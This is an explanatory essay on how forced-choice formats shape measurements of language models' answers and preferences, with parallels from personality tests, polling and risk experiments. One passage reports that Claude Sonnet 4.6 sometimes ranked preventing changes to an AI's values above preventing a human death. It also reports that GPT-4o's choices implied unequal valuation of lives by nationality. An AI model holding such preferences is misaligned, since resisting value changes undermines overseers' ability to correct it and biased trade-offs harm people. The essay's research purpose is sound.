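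In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that multiple choice is useful for testing whether a model can check or compare answers, but not whether it can write them. They estimate that only about 7% of people's requests to ChatGPT involve checking or comparing. Multiple choice also works poorly for subjective questions. One question asks how someone will feel after failing a test and then passing it, and offers "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The official answer is "accomplished", but people found another option more plausible.

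One of their proposals is to have the model explain its choice. In their example, a model asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of chooses the letter for "fuel" but explains that they are forms of energy. The explanation shows that the model can produce the correct answer and that its reply contradicts itself, while the letter alone shows only a wrong answer.

They also suggest scoring rules that discourage guessing, such as deducting points for wrong answers and letting the model abstain. With four options, a correct answer could earn one point and a wrong one lose a third of a point. A random guess would then earn nothing on average (0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0), and the evaluator could see which questions the model skipped.

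### What happens to answers that software cannot read

When a model doesn't follow the format, the evaluator has to decide how to score its reply. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with 60 replies correct, 20 wrong and 20 unreadable. Dropping the unreadable replies gives a score of 75%, and counting them as wrong gives 60%. If the evaluator asks those 20 questions again and half of the new replies are correct, the score is 70%.

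Dropping unreadable replies can remove contradictions from the results. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) left out the 1.3% of replies that its software couldn't read. In almost half of these, the model had given several contradictory answers. The researchers describe such failures as genuine problems with the models, but excluding them keeps them from lowering the accuracy score. The effect is small when unreadable replies are rare. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excluded only 71 of 102,048 replies as refusals or otherwise unreadable.

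Scoring software can also misread correct answers. When Lee and colleagues first scored the mathematics problems, they used fixed rules to find the answer in each reply, and structured formats appeared to reduce accuracy by 10.1 points. When they used a language model to compare the replies with the correct answers, the loss was 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the scoring rather than the models' reasoning.

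Some evaluators assign a default score when they can't read a model's answer. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a panel of models to rate how harmful medical answers are. If the software can't read a rating, it asks the model again for a number from 0 to 10 and, if that fails, for "low", "medium" or "high". If it can't read that reply either, it records 0.1, the same score as for "low". A model that objected to the question could therefore be recorded as finding little harm. The software marks every score that came from a retry, about 2.2% of the total, so other researchers can check them.

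Retries work best when the problem is superficial. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested nine models that received an error message after each invalid reply. 28.2% of attempts failed, but 97.4% of runs eventually produced everything required. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every first attempt, often because it added formatting marks around the JSON. These marks had disappeared by the third attempt, and every later failure came from breaking a length limit. The completion rate alone does not show how much correction Haiku needed.

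Retries can't correct a reply that is valid but wrong, because the software won't reject it. The calendar entry for a 180-minute meeting would pass. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with files on a personal computer, has an explicit rule to repeat a task if the answer is empty or unreadable, but never because it is wrong. The rule prevents evaluators from retrying until the model succeeds, but it still gives a model another chance after an unreadable reply.

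Andrews and Sarkar also retried failed requests, including refusals and malformed replies. In their experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, about 1.2% of requests needed a retry. Request limits caused about half of these retries, and errors from the provider or in the response caused most of the rest. The retries probably had little effect on the measured incoherence.

Retries can hide how often a model refuses. A model that refuses 90% of the time has a 65% chance of giving at least one valid answer in ten attempts. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether models can identify universal cultural norms, avoids this problem by keeping unreadable replies in a separate "unknown" category. Its software first parses an unreadable reply again with looser rules and then asks the model again, but asking again never produced a readable answer.

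Retrying the same prompt until the reply is valid has the same effect as rescaling whole answers. The model that says "it depends" 96% of the time would eventually answer "yes" in 75% of cases and "no" in 25%, just as it did with masking. Getting a valid reply would take 25 attempts on average, so an evaluator who kept the rejected replies would have about 24 "it depends" answers for each accepted one.

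## What do forced choices hide about a model's preferences?

When a model has to answer A or B, a strong preference, a slight one and no preference at all can produce the same reply. Researchers try to tell them apart by repeating the question and fitting a scale to the answers. These scales predict most of a model's choices, but they don't show how often it would have declined to choose, and a good overall fit can hide contradictions between individual choices.

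### Fitting a utility scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

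They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that measure how much the model prefers each outcome, that would explain these choices. Their method, a Thurstonian model, assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one comparison to the next along a bell curve, with average μ and variance σ². The outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

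Φ converts a number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. Software searches for the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices. Suppose it gives outcomes A, B and C average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts that the model will choose A over B and B over C 69% of the time each, and A over C 84% of the time.

The fit treats choices that the formula can't reproduce as random noise. If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time, no set of average utilities can match all three preferences, because A can't be both above and below C on one scale. If all three outcomes have the same variance, the best fit gives them equal average utilities and predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who sees only the utilities would conclude that the model is indifferent, even though its preferences are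 circular.

Researchers can check for this by testing how well the utilities predict choices left out of the fit. But the usual accuracy score only measures whether the utilities predict which outcome the model chooses more often. If the model chose A over C 60% of the time instead of the predicted 84%, the prediction would still count as correct.

By this measure, the utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between the options in each pair. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

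They also tested whether the utilities fitted to forced choices matched the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Probes trained on the same forced choices also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

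### What averaging conceals

A model that isn't allowed to answer "I don't mind" may express indifference by always picking the option in the same position. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as indifference, and average the two orders so that it counts as a 50–50 preference.

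This averaging made the utilities much better at predicting other choices. The improvement doesn't prove that the model is indifferent, though, because averaging would also help if a habit of picking the first option sometimes overrode a weak preference. The average would also be 50–50 for a model that answers at random, or for one that firmly prefers the car in one wording and the money in another.

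Averaging can even produce a consistent ranking from inconsistent ones. Suppose a model has these preferences in two versions of a test:

| | First version | Second version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses B over C | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Chooses A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The model's preferences form a cycle in both versions. In the first, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the second, it prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A. Yet the averages give a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C.

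Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something similar in real data. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, testing each model on six sets of scenarios in two presentation orders. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 tests. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, it moved the kind of violation Grok had ranked worst almost to the bottom of the list.

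When Wasson and colleagues averaged all twelve tests, four of the five models had consistent and nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual test. The researchers measured preferences from first-token probabilities, without letting the models reason, so written answers might be more stable. With any method, evaluators can check whether the average hides disagreement between tests by reporting the separate rankings alongside it.

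### When models can decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the results change when models can give a neutral answer. The study covered 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, taken from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure a model's "stated" preferences, the researchers asked it which of two values should generally take priority. To measure its "revealed" preferences, they used 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which two actions support different values. One dilemma, for example, involves an AI system monitoring a clinical trial.

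In the forced version, models had to choose one of two values or actions. The expanded version added two neutral answers, one for equal preference and one for "it depends". In this version, neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses to the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly picked an action, while versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model gave neutral answers nearly every time.

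The researchers ranked the 16 values by each model's stated preferences and again by its choices in the dilemmas, leaving out neutral answers. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. The last column of the table shows whether more capable models had higher correlations, among the 16 models with a capability score.

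| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings | Association with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (significant) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (not significant) |

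The answers a test allows can determine whether a researcher concludes that a model acts on its stated values, and that more capable models do so more consistently.

Allowing neutral answers probably helped in the abstract comparisons because it removed choices that meant little. Suppose a model has a real view on five comparisons involving privacy, and privacy wins four of them, or 80%. If the evaluator forces ten more choices on which the model has no view, and privacy wins half, its overall win rate falls to 60%. Ten such choices, also split evenly, would raise a value that won one of its five meaningful comparisons from 20% to 40%. The two win rates are now closer, so a few arbitrary answers could reverse their order.

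The test asked about every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, 1,200 questions in all, so enough decisive answers usually remained for a ranking. The dilemmas are a less direct measure, since each action can support several values. If a model answers "it depends" to 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain to rank 16 values. The dilemmas in which it still chooses may also be unusual. A correlation near zero then doesn't show that the model ignores its stated values, because the revealed ranking could be mostly noise.

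Mahajan and colleagues recommend including neutral answers in the analysis instead of discarding them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) shows one way to do this. It tested which of two conflicting sources 13 models would believe, first as a forced choice and then with "Can't be answered" as a third option. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two sources' answers, so they could still rank the sources when the model gave some probability to abstaining. The rankings stayed consistent for every model, and 11 of the 13 had the same ranking as in the forced choice. In this case, forcing a choice hid the models' doubt but hardly changed the order of their preferences.

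Models don't always use a neutral option when they should, as with the "insufficient evidence" option in Usman's forms. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) included "none of the above" in problems where the model had to select an option. When no option was suitable, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. No model chose it when a suitable option existed. The models in *Mind the Gap* may have overused neutral answers, if their training taught them to answer "it depends" to any question about values. A model's choice between a neutral and a definite answer therefore doesn't prove whether it has a preference.

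Even in a forced choice, an evaluator with access to token probabilities can measure how likely the model would be to give one of the options offered without the constraint. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) calls this probability the "completeness index". For the model that preferred to say "it depends" when asked whether a treatment was safe, the index is 0.04. Constrained decoding discards this total when it rescales the options' probabilities to sum to 1.

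### Contradictions that forced choices can reveal

Forced choices can still reveal some contradictions. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used almost the same prompt as Mazeika and colleagues but added questions designed to expose inconsistent preferences. They took outcomes from the original list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven. For example, a ladder about a recession might run from very deep to very mild. They kept 100 ladders after checks that included asking GPT-5.5 to rank the steps.

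The researchers compared every step with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question ten times in each order. If a model has coherent preferences, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same alternative. The seven win rates should therefore rise or stay level. A sequence of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes this monotonicity test. The same sequence with 48% as the fifth figure fails, because the model chooses the fifth version less often than the fourth, even though the fifth is better. Each language model produced 3,000 such sequences, and the table shows the share that passed.

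| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Small | not tested | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not tested |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | not tested |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | not tested |

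Even the best model failed about a fifth of the time. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, especially the smallest, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it.

When the models had to choose between two versions on the same ladder, they picked the one intended to be better 91% to 99% of the time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 99% on these direct comparisons but passed only 41.3% of the monotonicity tests. The contradiction appeared only when the models compared each version with something else.

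The test is strict, since a drop from ten wins in twenty to nine counts as a failure. But it is easy to pass for a model that always rejects every version of an outcome in favour of the alternative, because all seven win rates are then zero. Claude Opus 4.6's win rates changed little from step to step, which may partly explain why it did so well. Reasoning made a clear upward trend less common in the GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may also come from flatter sequences.

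Ajayi and colleagues also used isotonic regression, the averaging method that puts answers in order, to measure how closely a rising sequence could match each model's win rates. The average R² was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The GLM-4.5 base model, which had no training as a chatbot, scored 0.964 even though it passed only 10.1% of the monotonicity tests. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored 0.955. An evaluator who reported only R² would rate the base model slightly above Opus and miss how often its preferences reversed.

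These results don't contradict the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a model can be consistent about one list of outcomes and inconsistent about variations on those outcomes.

A model's preferences can also change with the task it is doing when asked to choose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task. They let the models reason briefly before choosing, then fitted a separate utility scale for each setting.

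The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

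Trade-offs between outcomes changed even more. Trhlik and colleagues estimated how much of one outcome the model would exchange for another by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. For the median pair, the highest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of the much larger changes they report may come from dividing by utilities close to zero, but that is less likely to affect the median. A single utility scale fitted to answers from one prompt would not show this variation.

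### Do fitted preferences influence other behaviour?

A model's choices can be predictable without affecting what it does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including saving people in different countries and enacting policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

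The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

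Work written for the incentive a model preferred won only 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The win rate didn't rise when the difference in utility between the two incentives was larger. If the models cared about the outcomes the way people care about a prize, they should have written better for the ones they preferred.

Models can write better when the prompt gives them a reason to. Work written with a direct instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the same prompt without the instruction, with a clear improvement in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The models' work was also worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work from a prompt with no cause.

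Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, although the effect of harmful causes makes this explanation less convincing. Or they may treat the quality of their writing as the user's decision, so their preferences about the world don't affect it. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, and they acknowledge that preferences might influence behaviour in other situations. Their results still show that a coherent ranking from forced choices is weak evidence that a model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highest.

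### From choices to prices

A choice between A and B shows which option a model prefers but not by how much. To measure the size of preferences, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a traveller or tenant would pay for flights, apartments or hotel rooms. Each prompt described what that person wanted, so the models were estimating someone else's preferences rather than reporting their own.

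The researchers asked two kinds of question in separate sessions. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. If one set of values, U, lies behind all the answers, then for item x at price p and item y at price q:

change in the second price = (U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p)

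Suppose a model's output puts the most the person would pay at $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. The first ticket is $100 below the person's maximum and the second is $150 below, so the second price could rise by $50 before the person was indifferent between the flights. If the model's answer to a direct question about that increase is $20, no single set of values can explain all three answers. If its answer is that the second ticket would have to be $30 cheaper, the two methods recommend different flights.

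Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and averaged 15 answers to each question to reduce random variation. Each of the nine test groups combined a type of item with a description of a person. For five of the models, no set of values could explain the answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the same was true in four groups.

With the best-fitting values, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. Part of this error could come from the formula, which assumes that price subtracts from value and so ignores budget limits.

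A record of choices alone would miss most of these contradictions. The two methods gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but they clearly favoured different offers in only 2% to 12.5%. The differences in amounts may not matter to someone who only needs to pick a flight, but they do matter to someone who uses the amounts to set a price. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they estimate.

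### The case for forcing a choice

Without forced choices, a model might never reveal how it trades one value against another. Almost any model will endorse both honesty and kindness, and "it depends" is often a reasonable answer when they conflict. But a model that acts for a user sometimes has to choose. When it decides whether to tell a patient's family an upsetting truth, it will favour one value over the other, and an evaluator may want to know beforehand which one. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to infer a model's priorities without making it choose between good things. They found the closest match between stated and revealed values when they allowed neutral answers in the abstract comparisons but still forced a choice in the dilemmas.

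Forced choices can also reveal preferences that a model would deny. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on its choices between saving different numbers of people in different countries. They note that it might deny valuing one country's people more if asked directly. An evaluator who accepted the denial would miss a bias that could influence the model's decisions. The exact ratio is less certain, because such trade-offs changed considerably when Trhlik and colleagues varied the task.

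An evaluator can learn both whether a model takes a side and which side it picks when forced by first offering neutral answers, then asking the same question as a forced choice in a separate session. Suppose each option comes first in half of 20 forced trials. If a model always answers "it depends" when allowed to but chooses A in 19 of the forced trials, it probably leans towards A when it has to choose. If it chooses A in ten, the evaluator should check whether it picked the first option each time. Survey researchers face a similar decision about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer.

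## What happened when researchers restricted people's answers?

Psychologists, pollsters and economists have restricted people's answers for decades, with mixed results. Forced choices make personality questionnaires harder to fake. Leaving out a "don't know" option barely changes the balance of opinion on most political questions, but it can distort the apparent views of people who know little about the issue. In experiments with gambles, economists can prevent contradictions by accepting only consistent answers, but they lose information that may help explain how people manage their money.

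### Personality tests and faking

An ordinary personality questionnaire asks people how well statements such as "I pay attention to details" describe them. A job applicant can agree with all the flattering ones. A forced-choice questionnaire might instead ask the applicant to rank three equally flattering statements, one each about being friendly, diligent and sociable, so that only one can come first.

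The obvious way to score these rankings can give very different people the same scores. Suppose there are ten sets of three statements, and a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Ana deserves 9, 8 and 7 out of 10 for friendliness, diligence and sociability, while Ben deserves 3, 2 and 1. Both put friendliness first, diligence second and sociability last in every set, so both get 20 points for friendliness, 10 for diligence and 0 for sociability. An employer would see no difference between them, even though Ana is more sociable than Ben is friendly.

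Everyone's scores add up to 30, whatever their traits. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. Like normalised probabilities, they show how a person's traits compare with each other but not how strong those traits are overall.

The fixed total also distorts the relations between traits, because gaining a point on one scale means losing a point on another. If there are k scales and the scores on each vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/(k − 1). For the "Big Five" traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness), that is −0.25. Yet agreeableness and conscientiousness have a correlation of 0.43 in the human data that Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) used to create realistic personalities in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. Simple scoring can therefore make positively correlated traits look negatively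 correlated.

In 2011, Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published a way to recover comparable scores, the Thurstonian item response model. It resembles the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices, but it ties the appeal of each statement to a trait:

appeal of a statement = a × θ

θ is the person's level of the trait, with 0 as the average, and a measures how strongly the statement reflects that trait. For a statement that describes the opposite of the trait, such as "I don't see things through" for diligence, a is negative. What matters for the choice is the difference in appeal. With two statements and no "about the same" option, the version that Okada and colleagues used becomes:

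P(first chosen over second) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = (a₁θ₁ − a₂θ₂) / √2 − κ

κ allows for the possibility that most people prefer one of the two statements. Software estimates all these values together from everyone's answers.

Differences in appeal can reveal a person's overall level. Suppose Ana's θ is 1 for both friendliness and diligence, and Ben's is −1 for both. If a is 1 for both a friendly statement and a diligent one, the difference in appeal is zero for both people, so researchers can't tell them apart by their choices. If the diligent statement is replaced with "I don't see things through", which has an a of −1, the difference is 2 for Ana and −2 for Ben. With κ at zero, Ana picks the friendly statement 80% of the time and Ben picks it 20% of the time.

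But this pair is also easy to fake, because Ben can see which statement is more flattering. Matching the statements more closely in how flattering they are makes faking harder but gives the model less information about how high a person's traits are overall. The model's estimates then depend on subtler clues, such as differences in how strongly the statements reflect the traits they measure.

Research on job applicants suggests that the format works fairly well despite this. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier meta-analyses as showing that well-designed forced-choice questionnaires are much harder to fake than ordinary ones and better predict important work outcomes. But one of those meta-analyses, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019), also found that applicants' scores rose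 more on traits that were highly relevant to the job. Two statements can be equally flattering in general even if one is more useful to someone applying for a sales job.

### Forced choices and flattering answers from models

Okada and colleagues tested whether the same format limits faking by language models. Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented people whose Big Five scores the researchers had set. Each model rated 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point scale. It also compared the same statements in 30 pairs, choosing which one described the person better and by how much. The models answered both questionnaires twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

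The researchers call the paired format graded forced choice, although a model could still avoid choosing because the middle of the scale means "about the same". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and software then selected pairs with nearly equal ratings, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". The largest difference within a pair was 0.18 points. As a check, the two models rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

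With the ordinary questionnaire, the instruction to impress moved all five traits in the flattering direction for all nine models, and all 45 changes were statistically significant. These changes were about as large as those that a meta-analysis by Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) found in people told to fake. With the matched pairs, only four of the 45 were significant. The other 41 weren't necessarily zero, because with 50 personas and a strict correction for multiple tests, an average change had to be about half as large as its standard deviation across personas to count as significant.

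Part of the improvement may come from the questionnaire's design. The researchers matched the statements so closely that no pair mixes a flattering statement with an unflattering one. If a model exaggerates all of a person's good qualities equally, the differences within the pairs hardly change, and neither do the estimated scores. The model might therefore still be presenting the person just as favourably as before, without this showing in the scores.

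The estimated scores still contained a good deal of information about the invented people. When the models were told to answer honestly, the correlation between the estimated and true scores was at least 0.5 for most models with the paired format, though it was often higher with the ordinary format. The paired format was at a disadvantage because it produced 30 answers instead of 60. Okada and colleagues recommend the paired format when a model has a reason to make a good impression, and suggest that ordinary ratings may be better otherwise.

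### Leaving out "don't know"

Pollsters disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Some think offering it means people don't have to invent an opinion. Others think it lets people with real opinions avoid the effort of working them out, which survey researchers call satisficing.

The most influential evidence for leaving out a "no opinion" option comes from *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), in which Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often if they had less education, made little effort, answered in secret instead of aloud, or had reached a later part of the survey. Leaving the option out didn't make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a deliberate change in the question, as it should have if the option had been screening out meaningless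 answers.

These are reasonable tests of quality, but people can answer consistently without knowing much. Someone who knows nothing about a particular tax may reject it every time because it is a tax. In the stock forecasts, GPT-OSS-120B usually repeated its contradictory answers exactly, so checking for consistency over time wouldn't have revealed the contradictions either.

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) ran an online experiment that asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half was offered a "don't know" option, and everyone could skip questions. Those offered "don't know" chose it or skipped 15% of the time. The others skipped only ten of 19,240 questions (0.05%), so being able to skip did not substitute for an explicit "don't know" option.

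When they were allowed to, 38.5% of participants said they didn't know whether to keep the federal estate tax. One participant who answered both forms of the question complained that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

For most policies, leaving out the "don't know" option had little effect on the balance between support and opposition. The average difference was one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The only policy with a significant difference was COVID vaccine mandates, at three points. But leaving out the option did affect whether a policy appeared to have majority support. On average, support made up 67.3% of all answers when "don't know" was not offered and 58.8% when it was.

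The effects were larger among people who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right. When these people had to choose, they were split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. When they could say "don't know", 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. Their support for abortion rights changed by seven points, and their support for an infrastructure bill by nearly six. Well-informed people's answers hardly changed on most of the issues.

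Guessing could explain this pattern. Suppose 70% of people with an opinion support a policy in both a well-informed and a poorly informed group, but 10% of the well-informed group and 60% of the poorly informed group have no opinion. If everyone must answer and people without an opinion guess at random, support will be 68% in the well-informed group (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50) and 58% in the poorly informed group (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50). A pollster would report a ten-point gap, even though support among people with an opinion is the same in both groups. In the experiment, leaving out "don't know" reversed which group appeared more supportive of abortion rights and of the infrastructure bill.

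Random guessing doesn't explain all the results, however. On capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, poorly informed people's answers did not move towards an even split when the "don't know" option was missing. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that people without a firm view may rely on whatever consideration comes to mind, which can push their answers in either direction. Some may also have had real opinions that they chose not to work out when they could answer "don't know", as Krosnick and colleagues would expect.

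Leaving out the "don't know" option may also help when the honest answer is embarrassing. Elkjær and Wlezien cite earlier research in which people used it to avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration.

A follow-up question can reveal some of the uncertainty that a forced answer hides. After each opinion, the researchers asked how sure the person was. People who'd had to choose were less sure on average than people who'd been offered "don't know", by 0.2 standard deviations, and the difference rose to 0.6 for the estate tax. But even without the "don't know" option, 91% on average said they were fairly or extremely sure, and 79% said so about the estate tax. Asking about confidence therefore identifies far fewer uncertain people than offering "don't know" does.

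### When 50% means "no idea"

Questions that ask for a probability often have no "don't know" option, and some people seem to answer 50% instead. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty=50%?* (1999) that these people may mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea, rather than that the event is as likely to happen as not.

This can seriously distort an average. If 80 people think a house has a 1% chance of catching fire in the next year, and 20 people who have no idea write 50%, the average is 10.8%. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that the public greatly exaggerates the risk of fire.

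The problem also affects Zhu and Griffiths' explanation of why models contradict themselves, in which every stated probability is a compromise between an underlying estimate and 50%. A model that gives its estimate in four sessions out of five and answers 50% in the fifth will have the same average as one that always gives the estimate a weight of 0.8 and 50% a weight of 0.2. An evaluator can distinguish the two by looking at the individual answers, because only the first model's answers cluster at 50%.

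If someone gives each of three candidates a 50% chance to mean "no idea", normalisation would hide that by changing each answer to a third. The result looks like a considered judgment that the race is even.

### Switching back and forth between gambles

The closest human parallel to enforced monotonicity comes from experiments on attitudes to risk. In a design that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, people make ten choices between two gambles. Gamble A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and gamble B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both gambles have a 10% chance of paying their higher prize. That chance rises by ten percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the last.

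Someone who only cares about the average prize should choose A four times and then B six times. A more cautious person should stay with A longer. But nobody should go back to A after choosing B, because each step makes B more attractive compared with A. The last choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85, so everyone should end with B.

Many people switch back to the option they first chose. Bruner (2008) reports that 13.2% of Holt and Laury's participants switched more than once, as did 12.9% and 20.0% of participants in two other studies. When prizes were 50 or 90 times larger, the share in Holt and Laury's study fell to 5.5%.

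Economists disagree about why people switch several times. People who don't care which gamble they get may choose arbitrarily in the middle of the list. When Andersen and colleagues let people say they were indifferent, 24.3% did so and only 5.8% switched several times, and the researchers took multiple switching as a sign of indifference. Bruner objects that if this were the whole explanation, clearer instructions should make no difference. In a later experiment, reported in *Multiple Switching Behaviour In Multiple Price Lists* (2011), Bruner read people a script before the written instructions, emphasising that only one of their decisions would determine their earnings. Multiple switching fell from 13.3% to 2.3% with one type of list and from 25.8% to 6.7% with another. Many of the contradictions therefore seem to have come from how researchers explained the task.

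Another solution is to ask people only for the row where they want to switch. Conte et al. (2026) explain that this makes the answers monotone automatically, because the form has room for only one switch. But Bruner could not have used such a form to find out how many contradictions the new script prevented, since every answer sheet would have shown exactly one switch.

Requiring a single switch does not correct mistakes caused by inattention or question order. In *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, Jack, McDermott and Sautmann treat never switching as a warning sign too, because inattentive people may choose the same column throughout. In an experiment in South Africa, they found that question order affected people's choices enough to distort the conclusions.

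By contrast, *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list* (Yu, Zhang and Zuo) tested a "nudge" that reduced multiple switching and improved the quality of people's decisions. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) developed a procedure that shows people their inconsistent choices and lets them reconsider, which gives the researcher both the original and the revised choices.

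The format can also change what people choose. *Elicitation using multiple price list formats* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2006) found that measured attitudes to risk depended on the procedure and the layout of the list, although people were generally cautious in all versions. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that people chose a risky gamble over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list than when the same choice was presented alone. A list may therefore give a consistent answer that differs from the one people would give to a single question.

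### The Rwandan experiment

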